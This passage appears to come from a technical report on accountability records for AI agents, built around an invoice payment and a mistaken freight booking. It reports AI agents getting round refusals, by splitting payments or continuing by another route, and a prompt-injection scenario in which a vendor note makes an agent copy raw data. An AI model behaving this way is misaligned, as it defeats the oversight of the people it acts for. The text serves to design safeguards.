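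Writing the same amount in a different format also changes the digest, so the software must format the amount once, before Ruiz sees it, and not change it afterwards.

### Verified and accepted approvals

Schrock's companion draft on linking approvals to action records has five binding requirements, labelled B1 to B5. The earlier discussion of empty approval fields described most of them as general rules. Applied to the invoice, they rule out the following cases:

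| Requirement | Case it rules out |
|---|---|
| B1, digest grounding | The record contains the words "approved by Ana Ruiz", but no signature or matching document |
| B2, action agreement | Ruiz's genuine approval of another invoice appears in this record |
| B3, verified versus accepted | A valid signature counts even though the auditor has no reason to trust the key |
| B4, fail-closed absence | The approval file is missing, and the auditor assumes it once existed |
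| B5, consistency | The approval inside the record differs from the one its digest refers to |

B3 is the hardest to apply because an approval with correct signatures and digests is verified but not yet accepted. To accept it, the relying party must also trust the source of the approver's key, and must have obtained that key or the directory's key through a separate channel. A fraudster could create a directory, enter a new key under "Ana Ruiz" and sign the €18,400 payment with it. The signatures and digests would all be correct, but the auditor should still reject the approval because the directory key isn't the one Harbour Foods supplied.

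Mih and colleagues require a verifier to report the signature, the digest, the validity window and any group approval as separate results. They forbid combining these results into a single "authorized" value. Even an accepted approval may not be enough, for example if the company's rule requires two people and only Ruiz has signed.

Verifiers can legitimately disagree about whether to accept that a key belongs to a particular person. The auditor may trust Harbour Foods' directory after inspecting how the company enrols its staff, while a supplier in another country may verify the same signature and have no opinion about who holds the key.

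### Did the approval come first?

The time on Ruiz's signature comes from her device or the approval service, and either could be wrong. An independent timestamping authority could certify that it received her signature at 09:52, and nobody at Harbour Foods could change that time.

But as Mih and colleagues point out, a timestamp from a trusted authority cannot show that the approval preceded the action, because the authority saw only the signature. Suppose the platform had paid at 09:40, asked Ruiz to sign at 09:52 to cover the mistake, and then entered 10:00 as the payment time. The authority's timestamp would be correct even though Ruiz approved the payment after it was made.

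To determine which event came first, the auditor needs a source that observed both, or two records that can be put in order. The payment gateway qualifies if it checks the approval and then releases the money itself. In Schrock's strongest type of deployment, the system that carries out the action checks the approval first. In a weaker type, separate software between the agent and its payment credentials does the checking, and an operator who controls the code can bypass it. In the weakest, actions run regardless of approval and the receipts are only for later audit, so they are poor evidence of order, however good their signatures are.

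Harbour Foods could also get evidence from its bank. If the payment reference includes the digest of Ruiz's signed approval, the bank statement shows that the approval existed when the bank received the instruction. This doesn't depend on anyone's clock, because nobody could have computed the digest before she signed. A written-out SHA-256 digest takes 64 characters, and the reference on an ordinary euro transfer has room for 140.

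An independent timestamp is more useful against stolen keys. A thief who obtained Ruiz's key in December could sign a false approval and date it October. Schrock notes that a verifier can't tell it from a real one by the date inside the receipt. A timestamp or log entry made in October would prove that a real approval was signed before the theft. If the relying party needs that proof and doesn't have it, the draft requires the result to be "indeterminate".

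### Authority to approve

Ruiz's signature is useful only if she was the right person to approve the payment. Version 5 of Harbour Foods' payment rule requires the controller's approval, and her directory entry should show that she held that role when she signed. The gateway must work out the required approver from the rule. If it accepted whichever approver the bundle named, an attacker could submit a valid signature from a junior clerk.

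If Ruiz lets a deputy approve payments during her holiday, the deputy can approve only payments that Ruiz delegated and could have approved herself. Schrock recommends at most two steps of delegation. Keeping the directory correct after an approver leaves the company is a separate problem.

For larger payments, Harbour Foods might require signatures from any two of three named officers. Each officer would sign a context with the same action digest and the same `authorization_instance`, but with a different nonce. The payment is authorised only if both signatures arrive before the window closes. The shared instance value stops an attacker from combining one officer's signature from an abandoned attempt on Monday with another officer's signature from a separate attempt on Tuesday.

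The draft also bars whoever initiates an action from approving it. The verifier applies this rule by comparing identifiers, which prevents buy-7 from approving its own payment. But if Ruiz had told buy-7 to pay the invoice, the initiator would still be buy-7, and the verifier would accept her approval. An accountant would call that a failure of separation of duties, since the same person requested and approved the payment. Harbour Foods should therefore record who instructed the agent and bar that person from approving as well.

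Schrock acknowledges that the rule can't stop two officers from colluding, one person from controlling two enrolled identities, or someone from forcing an approver to sign. The receipts only make it easier to see whose keys were used.

An agent can also get around the threshold by splitting a payment. If Ruiz refused the €18,400 payment, buy-7 could propose two payments of €9,200, neither of which needs her approval. Her signed refusal would cover only the original request. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners' permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests and then watched the agent continue by another route. Harbour Foods' rule should apply to the total paid on an invoice, and a refusal should block further payments on that invoice until a person lifts the block.

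### Approving in advance

An authorisation receipt requires a person to be available for each action. Other designs let the person sign a set of limits and leave the agent to act within them.

In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) proposes that the user sign a receipt before the agent starts work. The receipt lists permitted actions, prohibitions that the agent's operator can't override, and a start and end time. It also contains a digest of the operator's instructions to the agent, so if the operator later changes them, the user can prove it. The receipt must be in an append-only log before the agent gets control, and the log's time takes precedence over the user's clock. The current version of the proposal expires on 15 December 2026 unless Nelson renews it.

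Nelson is mainly concerned with a user who doesn't fully trust the operator. This fits a consumer, or a company whose accounting firm runs the agent, better than it fits Harbour Foods, which runs buy-7 for itself. A delegation receipt could show that Harbour Foods allowed buy-7 to pay suppliers in October, but not that Ruiz approved this invoice. The protocol has a "micro-receipt" for that, which covers a single action outside the original permission. Each receipt includes the signer's public key, but a verifier needs a separate source to learn whose key it is.

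Payment mandates apply a similar idea to shopping. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the payment companies that the agent may pay. The merchant signs the checkout first, and both mandates refer to it by digest. The merchant and the buyer therefore both commit to the price, whereas Schrock's receipt doesn't require the merchant to do so.

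If an AP2 user is present, they see the final checkout and approve it on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. This comes close to Ruiz's approval of one exact payment. If the user will be absent, they sign an "open" mandate in advance that sets conditions for the purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100. The agent later finds the shoes and uses its own key to sign the "closed" mandate for the actual purchase.

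In the first mode, the action record can name the user as approver. In the second, the user approved the conditions and the agent chose the purchase, so the record should give the approver's status as "none" and list the open mandate as the basis.

| Evidence | What the person signs | Who approved the exact payment |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation receipt | One exact action | The named approver |
| Delegation receipt | A range of permitted and forbidden actions | Nobody, unless there is a micro-receipt |
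| AP2, user present | A final checkout and its payment | The user |
| AP2, user absent | Conditions for a later purchase | Nobody; the agent chose it |

AP2 also allows a verifier to rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential, so a relying party that wants evidence from the person should check whose key it is relying on. AP2 relies on the shopping agent not to present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. Because AP2 elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker, merchants and payment companies would be wise to track used mandates themselves.

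AP2 isn't a finished standard. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that on 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance announced two lines of work on agents. Its payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is working from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a framework for recording what a user authorised. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes these two contributions as a starting point for the payments group to evaluate and develop. For authentication, the FIDO Alliance announced a new group with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

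EMVCo, the technical body for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that the framework would give the parties to a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorised. None of this is ready for Harbour Foods' supplier invoices. AP2's first version supports cards and similar methods, and its documentation lists real-time bank transfers as future work.

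### What no signature proves

A valid signature from Ruiz's device doesn't prove that she read the screen, understood it or acted freely. It is also no evidence that the invoice was genuine, that the payment was legal, or that the bank carried it out.

Schrock regards a misleading screen as the most serious risk in the protocol. Ruiz might see €18,400 for her usual supplier while her device signs a payment to a thief. In February 2025, thieves used a similar method to take about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. They altered the wallet service's web page, so the exchange's authorised signers saw a routine transfer but signed something else. Requiring several signatures didn't help, because every signer relied on the same altered page.

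For high-value payments, Schrock requires a second display that the approval service doesn't control. For instance, the bank could send the amount and account number to Ruiz's phone. The optional `display_hash` can also show that the text prepared for her screen matched the payment, but neither measure shows whether she read the details carefully.

### How often people approve the wrong action

Experiments suggest people often approve actions they should refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Each person saw 12 requests, six of them unsafe, on one of four types of screen.

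In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
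|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. After adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

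Approval screens for payments should therefore show both the payment details and their source. If buy-7 took the supplier's account number from an email that morning, Ruiz needs to know that. Otherwise, she may approve a wrong number, and a signature covering that exact number would prove only that she approved it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually approved about 40% of the excessive ones.

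Another group could set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They did worse, letting through 148 excessive actions, about 60%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 actions went ahead because someone approved them when asked. Fewer prompts (10.9 per person on average, down from 18) didn't make people more careful. Harbour Foods' €10,000 rule has the same problem, because it only determines when Ruiz is asked and leaves the judgement to her.

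These figures don't predict how a professional controller who knows her suppliers would perform. Neither experiment lasted long enough to measure how attention declines over weeks of approvals. Real fraud is much rarer than the unsafe requests in these tests, which probably makes it easier to miss.

Evidence from everyday use is thinner but points the same way. In a survey of 16 users of AI agents, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that three read permission prompts carefully and 13 chose "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure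 to keep working rather than growing trust in the agent.

Schrock therefore wants signed approvals only for rare, high-risk actions, and would use fixed limits and lists of approved payees for the rest. The draft recommends monitoring how long approvers take and how often they refuse. It also suggests drills, with the approvers' prior consent, in which the screen deliberately shows something different from the action being approved.

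Harbour Foods could start with its existing records. If they show that Ruiz usually signs within three seconds and has never refused a payment, the auditor should doubt that anyone is reviewing the payments, even if every signature is valid. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with full information typically took more than half a minute per decision.

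## Carrying responsibility through chains of agents

Ana Ruiz is responsible only for the one payment she approved. At 10:04, four minutes after making that payment, buy-7 asks Corvo Freight's agent, freight-3, to book delivery of the goods to Rotterdam, but freight-3 books space on a ship to Antwerp.

The booking is a new action and needs its own record, in which most of the accountable parties change:

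| Role | Payment by buy-7 | Booking by freight-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Harbour Foods | Harbour Foods, which ordered the delivery |
| Deploying organisation | Harbour Foods | Corvo Freight |
| Approver | Ana Ruiz | "None", with the Corvo rule that required no approval |
| Agent owner | The post held by Ben Okafor | A post at Corvo Freight |
| Platform provider | The supplier of buy-7's platform | The supplier of freight-3's platform |

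If Corvo's software copied the list of parties from the payment record, Ruiz would appear to have approved a booking she never saw. Each record should therefore name its own parties. The two records should also share a trace identifier and a delegation chain, which lists in order who passed authority to whom.

Even the principal needs checking, because a freight company may book a ship on its customer's behalf or in its own name. If Corvo books in its own name, Corvo is the carrier's customer, and the carrier can't bill Harbour Foods. The contract determines which applies, so the principal's entry should cite it. Under Corvo's terms, it books on behalf of Harbour Foods.

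### Delegation and impersonation

When buy-7 contacts Corvo, it can identify itself in two ways. With delegation, the agent acts for someone else and both stay visible. With impersonation, only the principal is visible. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard RFC 8693, describe an impersonator as indistinguishable from the principal within the rights it has received. In Corvo's log, the difference might look like this:

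```
Impersonation:
2026-10-14T10:04:00Z request_delivery caller=harbour-foods

Delegation:
2026-10-14T10:04:00Z request_delivery caller=buy-7 on_behalf_of=harbour-foods
```

The impersonation line is enough for Corvo to bill the right company, but nobody can tell from it whether an employee, buy-7 or some other program made the request.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) is an early statement of the alternative. It proposes building on existing login and authorisation standards so that third parties can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for what it is doing. It also proposes that agents check each other, so that an insurer's agent could detect another agent posing as a hospital's.

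In one of their hypothetical cases, impersonation can cause harm as well as hide its source. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as the doctor and hands over every record, including a video that the agent can't process. The agent suggests a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat. With information about the agent's limits, the portal could have requested a human review.

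South and colleagues tie each agent to a human user, which suits a consumer better than a company. For buy-7, the principal should be Harbour Foods, because Okafor doesn't personally order the goods.

Impersonation also weakens evidence of approval. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, points out that if an agent runs with the principal's own credentials, the evidence can't establish that someone other than the agent gave the approval. Some older systems accept only a user's login. In that case, Harbour Foods should at least note in its own records that buy-7 was using the login.

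### Nested actor claims

OAuth is the standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without knowing their password. An authorisation server issues an access token, a piece of data that the app presents with each request. Under RFC 8693, a program can exchange one token for another that suits the next system in the chain.

For the booking, freight-3 sends Corvo's authorisation server a token for Harbour Foods (the subject token) and a token for itself (the actor token). The server may then issue a token that identifies both. The actor token is optional, and without it freight-3 can only impersonate Harbour Foods. Whether the carrier can identify freight-3 therefore depends on one optional parameter and the server's policy.

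The claims about identity in the new token could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.corvofreight.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.carrier.example",
  "sub": "harbour-foods",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://login.corvofreight.example",
    "sub": "freight-3",
    "act": {
      "iss": "https://agents.platform.example",
      "sub": "buy-7"
    }
  }
}
```

`iss` is the token's issuer, `aud` is the system that should accept the token, and `sub` is the party the token is about. The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, freight-3, and each `act` nested inside it identifies an earlier actor.

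This history is useful but has weaknesses as evidence of responsibility. The carrier may base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only", so the carrier need not have checked buy-7's entry. The exchange also creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so an auditor may need the server's records to connect them.

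The token identifies programs, not the companies that deploy them. The issuer next to buy-7 is its platform provider, and a careless reader could mistake that company for the deploying organisation. A program that exchanges its token twice in a row can appear twice, so the number of entries isn't a reliable count of participants.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, add that `act` doesn't contain the limits that applied at each step. The authorisation server also writes `act` without signed confirmation from the agent that delegated the task. If Corvo's server entered buy-7 by mistake, nothing in the token would show the error. To address this, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) proposes signed evidence for each earlier step. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to represent actors and their types, which currently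 varies between kinds of token. All three are individual drafts, and the April versions of the last two have expired.

### Delegation as a separate record

Kühlewind and Birkholz record the delegation separately from the token. Each record identifies who gave authority, who received it, what it covered and any constraints, such as an expiry time. When buy-7 contacts freight-3, the record would show that buy-7 passed on authority to book one delivery, but not its authority to pay invoices.

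Kühlewind and Birkholz require the set of delegation records to be append-only, so no participant may remove or reorder earlier actors. Corvo's agent may add the carrier's booking system after itself, but it must leave buy-7 in place. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want each crossing between companies recorded in enough detail that an auditor on either side can understand it without access to the other's systems.

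Corvo can still delete a line in its own database despite an append-only rule, so the protection in this design comes from comparing records that different parties made. An outside service records the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. If freight-3's log contains "Rotterdam" but the carrier received "Antwerp", the two records won't match.

The draft doesn't yet define the final format of the chain, or how to reconcile the simple list in a record with the chain in a token. It also offers no solution for a service that refuses to record what happened, or for operators who all collude.

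### Chains that each actor signs

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "declared" from "verified" chains. In a declared chain, the recipient trusts the authorisation server to identify the earlier actors correctly. In a verified chain, each actor also signs a statement of its own step, which covers the actors it was allowed to see and the system it was about to call.

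The server then ties each step to the one before. In simplified form:

```
link(n) = SHA-256( workflow details, link(n-1), SHA-256(signed step n) )
```

Altering buy-7's signed step later would therefore change every link after it. The server signs each link, and the workflow keeps one identifier throughout. The links contain only digests, so somebody has to keep the signed statements for as long as an auditor might need them. For privacy, the draft also has options for showing the next recipient only some of the earlier actors.

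An actor joins the chain only when it calls another system. If freight-3 had entered the delivery in Corvo's own database without calling the carrier, the chain would have ended with buy-7 and omitted freight-3, the agent that made the mistake.

An optional receiver acknowledgement fills this gap. Corvo signs a statement that it "accepted responsibility" for this request. It may sign only after completing the work or saving enough information to honour the request later. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a downstream agent that bills only for work it accepted.

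If the delivery went to the wrong port, the acknowledgement would prove that Corvo took the job but not that Rotterdam was the destination. It identifies the recipient, the target system and the token, but has no standard field for the content of the order. The parties can include a request number, but both must then keep the request it refers to. A safer approach is to include a digest of the full delivery request in the acknowledgement Corvo signs.

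Crossing between companies creates another difficulty. Corvo's server may replace Harbour Foods' identifier with a local alias, and the draft defines no cryptographic proof that the two refer to the same party, so the carrier has to trust Corvo's server. The current version of the draft expires on 17 December 2026.

### What delegation between organisations requires

Reece's draft doesn't offer another format. It sets out ten requirements that any solution should meet when agents of separately run organisations delegate to each other. Several of them bear directly on accountability:

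- Each step may only narrow the authority it passes on, and the recipient must be able to verify this.
- Agents in the middle must not be able to change the principal without detection.
- Each participant's records should be hard to alter unnoticed and should fit together into one account, because no single organisation sees the whole chain.
- If the principal requires a human decision for some kinds of action, that requirement must survive every step. A recipient that doesn't understand the requirement must refuse the action.

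For example, if Harbour Foods required a person to approve any change of port, freight-3 would have to pass that condition to the carrier with the booking.

| Approach | Evidence for earlier steps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nested actor claims (Jones and colleagues) | The authorisation server's word | The limits at each step, and the companies behind the programs |
| Delegation records (Kühlewind and Birkholz) | Records from several participants, which an auditor compares | The final formats, and participants who refuse to record |
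| Verified actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | A signature from each actor, plus linked digests | The content of the order, and proof that an alias matches the principal |
| Requirements (Reece) | None, since the draft specifies no mechanism | How to meet them |

Verified chains come closest to the tamper resistance Reece asks for, but they provide little evidence of whether each agent stayed within its authority. Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism meets all the needs. Harbour Foods and Corvo can get most of the benefit by agreeing in a contract to use a common trace identifier, sign requests and acceptances, and keep both.

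### Who answers for the wrong port

With such an agreement, the chain for the delivery could look like this. NLRTM and BEANR are the United Nations codes for Rotterdam and Antwerp, and the other identifiers are invented.

```json
{
  "trace_id": "order-8841",
  "chain": [
    {
      "step": 1,
      "from": "HARBOURFOODSEXAMPL00",
      "to": "buy-7",
      "deployed_by": "HARBOURFOODSEXAMPL00",
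      "authority": "pay invoices and order deliveries",
      "basis": "agent-configuration buy-7, version 12",
      "signed_by": ["HARBOURFOODSEXAMPL00"]
    },
    {
      "step": 2,
      "at": "2026-10-14T10:04:00Z",
      "from": "buy-7",
      "to": "freight-3",
      "deployed_by": "CORVOFREIGHTEXAMPL00",
      "authority": "book one delivery",
      "port": "NLRTM",
      "request_digest": "sha256:a91c...",
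      "signed_by": ["buy-7", "CORVOFREIGHTEXAMPL00"]
    },
    {
      "step": 3,
      "at": "2026-10-14T10:06:00Z",
      "from": "freight-3",
      "to": "booking.carrier.example",
      "deployed_by": "CARRIERCOEXAMPLE0000",
      "authority": "reserve space on one ship",
      "port": "BEANR",
      "request_digest": "sha256:3f07...",
      "signed_by": ["freight-3", "CARRIERCOEXAMPLE0000"]
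    }
  ]
}
```

`deployed_by` identifies the company that deployed the receiving agent or system. In steps 2 and 3, the sender signs the request and the receiving company signs to confirm that it accepted those exact contents.

| Step | Named in the chain | Decision | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harbour Foods and buy-7 | Letting buy-7 order deliveries, and within what limits | Harbour Foods |
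| 2, request | buy-7 | Choosing Corvo and asking for Rotterdam | Harbour Foods |
| 2, acceptance | Corvo Freight and freight-3 | Taking the job as requested | Corvo Freight |
| 3, request | freight-3 | Booking Antwerp | Corvo Freight |
| 3, acceptance | The carrier | Reserving space to the port in the request | The carrier |

The port changed between steps 2 and 3, while Corvo was handling the order. Corvo therefore has to explain the error to Harbour Foods, although what Corvo owes depends on their contract. Harbour Foods is still accountable to any of its own customers who expected the goods in Rotterdam.

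If step 2 had contained BEANR, Harbour Foods would have had to look at buy-7 first. If step 3 had contained NLRTM and the ship had gone to Antwerp anyway, the question would have been for the carrier.

The case is harder if buy-7 leaves the port blank and freight-3 fills in the one from the previous order, because both agents may have followed their own company's rules. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. The record should show that freight-3 took the port from a stored default, and the contract should determine who bears the risk of an incomplete order.

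Corvo may also use several agents internally, with one planning routes and another making bookings. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, requires every entry to identify the requester, the planning agent, the executing agent, the tool, the authority and the rules in force. A summary such as "the agent decided on Antwerp" would not show whether the planner chose the port or the booking agent misread the plan.

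Harbour Foods can't reasonably inspect every agent that Corvo uses. For long chains, *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "liability firebreaks", set points at which an agent would either assume full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Corvo itself would have to accept this liability in its contract with Harbour Foods. The contract could also require freight-3 to stop and ask for new authority if no ship to Rotterdam was available.

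### Where chains break

Few companies could produce the chain above. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The paper infers that this kind of accountability may be absent in about three-quarters of deployments. The survey doesn't support that inference, because a company that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments also falls outside the 28%.

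**Shared service accounts.** A service account is a login for software. If freight-3 and two other Corvo agents log in to the carrier's system as "corvo-bookings", the carrier's log doesn't show which one made a booking. The account may have a registered owner, but that person didn't make the booking. The record should give the account, list the agents that could have used it, and mark the acting agent "unknown". Claimants can still identify Corvo as the deploying organisation and send it the claim, but finding the fault is harder.

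An API key is a fixed string that a program sends to gain access, and anyone who copies it can use it. The record should give an identifier for the key (never the key itself) and the company that received the key. If there is any sign that the key has leaked, the record should list even the organisation behind the request as "unknown".

**Steps with no common token.** Sweeney (2026), whose company is building a product for delegating credentials, raised this problem on an IETF mailing list in response to the auditing proposal. A consumer's agent may shop at many retail sites that support login only by session cookie, the small file that keeps a browser logged in, so the retailer sees the customer but not the chain of agents acting for them. Sweeney asked for evidence tied to the content of the action, whether or not the receiving site uses OAuth.

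A shared digest of the booking request would let an auditor match Corvo's record with the carrier's. If the auditor has matched them only by time and order number, the record should label the link "inferred", because two similar bookings a minute apart could easily lead to a wrong match.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI applications to data and other software. South and colleagues noted in January 2025 that MCP offered communication and optional access controls, but no broader identity management. Its July 2026 release partly addressed this by letting companies decide centrally, through the identity system they use for staff, which agents may reach which systems.

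In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, Duraphe (2026) calls this a real improvement but notes that MCP still has no built-in standards for tracing and logging. Corvo could therefore prove that freight-3 had access to the booking tool but have no record from the tool of what freight-3 requested. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat missing evidence about the system that ran an action as a fact worth recording. The record should likewise state that the tool kept no record and that freight-3 is the only source for the result.

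**Credentials outside the chain.** An agent may hold a valid delegation but act through another route, such as a browser in which an employee is already logged in. Reece points out that checking the delegation proves what authority the agent presented, but not that the agent used it for the action. The record therefore needs to include the credential the receiving system accepted. If that credential differs from the one in the chain, the basis of authority for that step is "unknown".

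If the carrier's system had accepted only the shared login and had kept no signed request, step 3 should have looked more like this:

```json
{
  "step": 3,
  "at": "2026-10-14T10:06:00Z",
  "from": {
    "status": "unknown",
    "reason": "shared service account",
    "authenticated_as": "corvo-bookings",
    "possible_agents": ["freight-3", "freight-4", "freight-5"],
    "deployed_by": "CORVOFREIGHTEXAMPL00"
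  },
  "to": "booking.carrier.example",
  "port": "BEANR",
  "link_to_step_2": "inferred from order number and time",
  "receiver_record": "none",
  "asserted_by": "CORVOFREIGHTEXAMPL00"
}
```

If Corvo later finds evidence that freight-3 made the booking, it should add a new signed entry that refers to this one. Overwriting "unknown" would hide that Corvo couldn't identify the agent at the time.

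Nian and colleagues suggest measuring attribution completeness, the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain. If an auditor could do this for 150 of 200 Harbour Foods deliveries, the score would be 75%. They also propose measuring the average number of steps recovered, which would help show whether chains usually break early or late. Harbour Foods should count only links that someone has verified. Otherwise, a supplier that guesses at missing names would score better than one that reports "unknown".

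## Keeping the named party current

Ben Okafor was buy-7's agent owner when it paid the €18,400 invoice. Suppose he leaves Harbour Foods on 30 November 2026 and Mei Tan takes over the next morning. If an auditor asks in January who is responsible for buy-7, the right answer could be Okafor, who was the owner when the payment ran, or Tan, who can deal with questions now.

The record needs separate fields for who was accountable on 14 October and who answers for the action today. Nobody should ever edit the first field, but the second can change with any resignation or takeover. A company that uses one field for both will eventually have either an outdated contact or a false record of who was accountable at the time.

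### A fixed entry and a linked successor

The action record identifies the agent owner by post, `buy-7-owner`, so Okafor's departure doesn't affect it. The names are in Harbour Foods' register of posts, which after the handover could look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "post": "buy-7-owner",
    "holder": "harbour-foods-staff:0147",
    "name": "Ben Okafor",
    "from": "2026-02-02",
    "entered_at": "2026-01-28T09:15:00Z"
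  },
  {
    "post": "buy-7-owner",
    "holder": "harbour-foods-staff:0233",
    "name": "Mei Tan",
    "from": "2026-12-01",
    "entered_at": "2026-11-16T13:40:00Z",
    "replaces": "harbour-foods-staff:0147",
    "reason": "resignation"
  }
]
```

The second entry is the successor entry. Harbour Foods only ever adds lines to this register. To find the owner on a given day, the auditor takes the last line whose `from` date is on or before that day. If nobody had replaced Okafor, the new line should have given the holder as "none" from 1 December, because otherwise he would still appear to hold the post.

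Each line has two dates because companies often learn of changes late. If someone had entered Tan's appointment on 4 December, the register would still show that she became owner on 1 December. It would also show that anyone who looked up buy-7's owner on 2 December would have found Okafor.

Tan is responsible for buy-7's upkeep from 1 December. She can find the October file and explain it, but she isn't accountable for a permission review that Okafor skipped in September. Accountability for an approval doesn't pass to a successor either. If Ana Ruiz left too, the new controller could produce her signed approval, but Ruiz would still be accountable for the decision.

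### After another company buys Harbour Foods

Suppose Tern Group, another invented company, buys Harbour Foods in March 2027. The right entry depends on the legal form of the purchase.

| What Tern Group does | Who usually owes Harbour Foods' old debts | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the shares | Harbour Foods, which continues under a new shareholder | Nothing, unless the contact changes |
| Absorbs the company in a merger | Tern Group, because Harbour Foods ceases to exist | A successor for the principal and the deploying organisation |
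| Buys only the purchasing department, including buy-7 | Harbour Foods, unless the contract or local law moves the debts | A new deploying organisation for later actions only |

For a merger, the successor entry could be:

```json
{
  "type": "successor",
  "applies_to": {
    "scheme": "lei",
    "id": "HARBOURFOODSEXAMPL00",
    "roles": ["principal", "deploying_organisation"]
  },
  "successor": {
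    "name": "Tern Group",
    "scheme": "lei",
    "id": "TERNGROUPEXAMPLE0000"
  },
  "effective_at": "2027-03-01T00:00:00Z",
  "reason": "merger",
  "basis": "commercial-register entry of 2027-03-01",
  "contact": "agent-questions@terngroup.example",
  "signed_by": ["HARBOURFOODSEXAMPL00", "TERNGROUPEXAMPLE0000"]
}
```

The entry applies to an identifier, so it covers every action record that names Harbour Foods. Harbour Foods has to sign the entry before the merger takes effect, while its officers can still act for it. If they forget, a relying party can check the commercial register instead.

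Tern Group should also keep paying for the harbourfoods.example domain. The October record's contact address and the agent statement both use it. If the registration lapsed, a stranger could buy the domain, receive the auditor's questions and publish a new statement in Harbour Foods' name.

After both changes, an auditor would get these answers about the October payment:

| Question | Asked in October 2026 | Asked in January 2027 | Asked in April 2027 |
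|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the principal and deploying organisation? | Harbour Foods | Harbour Foods | Harbour Foods |
| Which company answers for the payment now? | Harbour Foods | Harbour Foods | Tern Group |
| Who was the agent owner? | Ben Okafor | Ben Okafor | Ben Okafor |
| Who looks after buy-7 now? | Ben Okafor | Mei Tan | Mei Tan, unless Tern Group appoints someone else |
| Who approved the payment? | Ana Ruiz | Ana Ruiz | Ana Ruiz |

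### Events that make a field wrong

A resignation is one of several events that can make a field out of date. For each event, Harbour Foods needs to know where the news first appears and how it reaches the systems that control buy-7.

| Event | What goes out of date | Who or what knows first | How the change should reach buy-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | The post's holder, or an approver's directory entry | Personnel system, often weeks ahead | The register gets a new holder, and the payment gateway rejects the leaver's key |
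| Change of role | The capacity in which someone may approve | Personnel system | The directory removes the old role but keeps the person |
| Leave | The available approver or contact | Absence calendar | The gateway sends requests to a deputy for the stated dates |
| Merger | The company that answers now | The companies' lawyers, then the commercial register | Tern Group issues a new agent statement, configuration and keys |
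| Lapsed registration | The status of the LEI | The LEI issuer | The company renews, and relying parties see the new status at their next lookup |
| Withdrawn permission | The agent's authority | The system where someone withdraws it | The next authorisation check fails |
| Compromised key | Trust in whatever the key signs | Often the person who lost the device, or a bank that notices a strange payment | The security team revokes the key, and the gateway rejects it |

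A change of role is the easiest to miss because nothing stops working. If Ruiz moves from controller to head of treasury, her staff number, phone and key all remain valid, and only her authority under the payment rule ends. Software that reacts only to disabled accounts would let her keep approving invoices.

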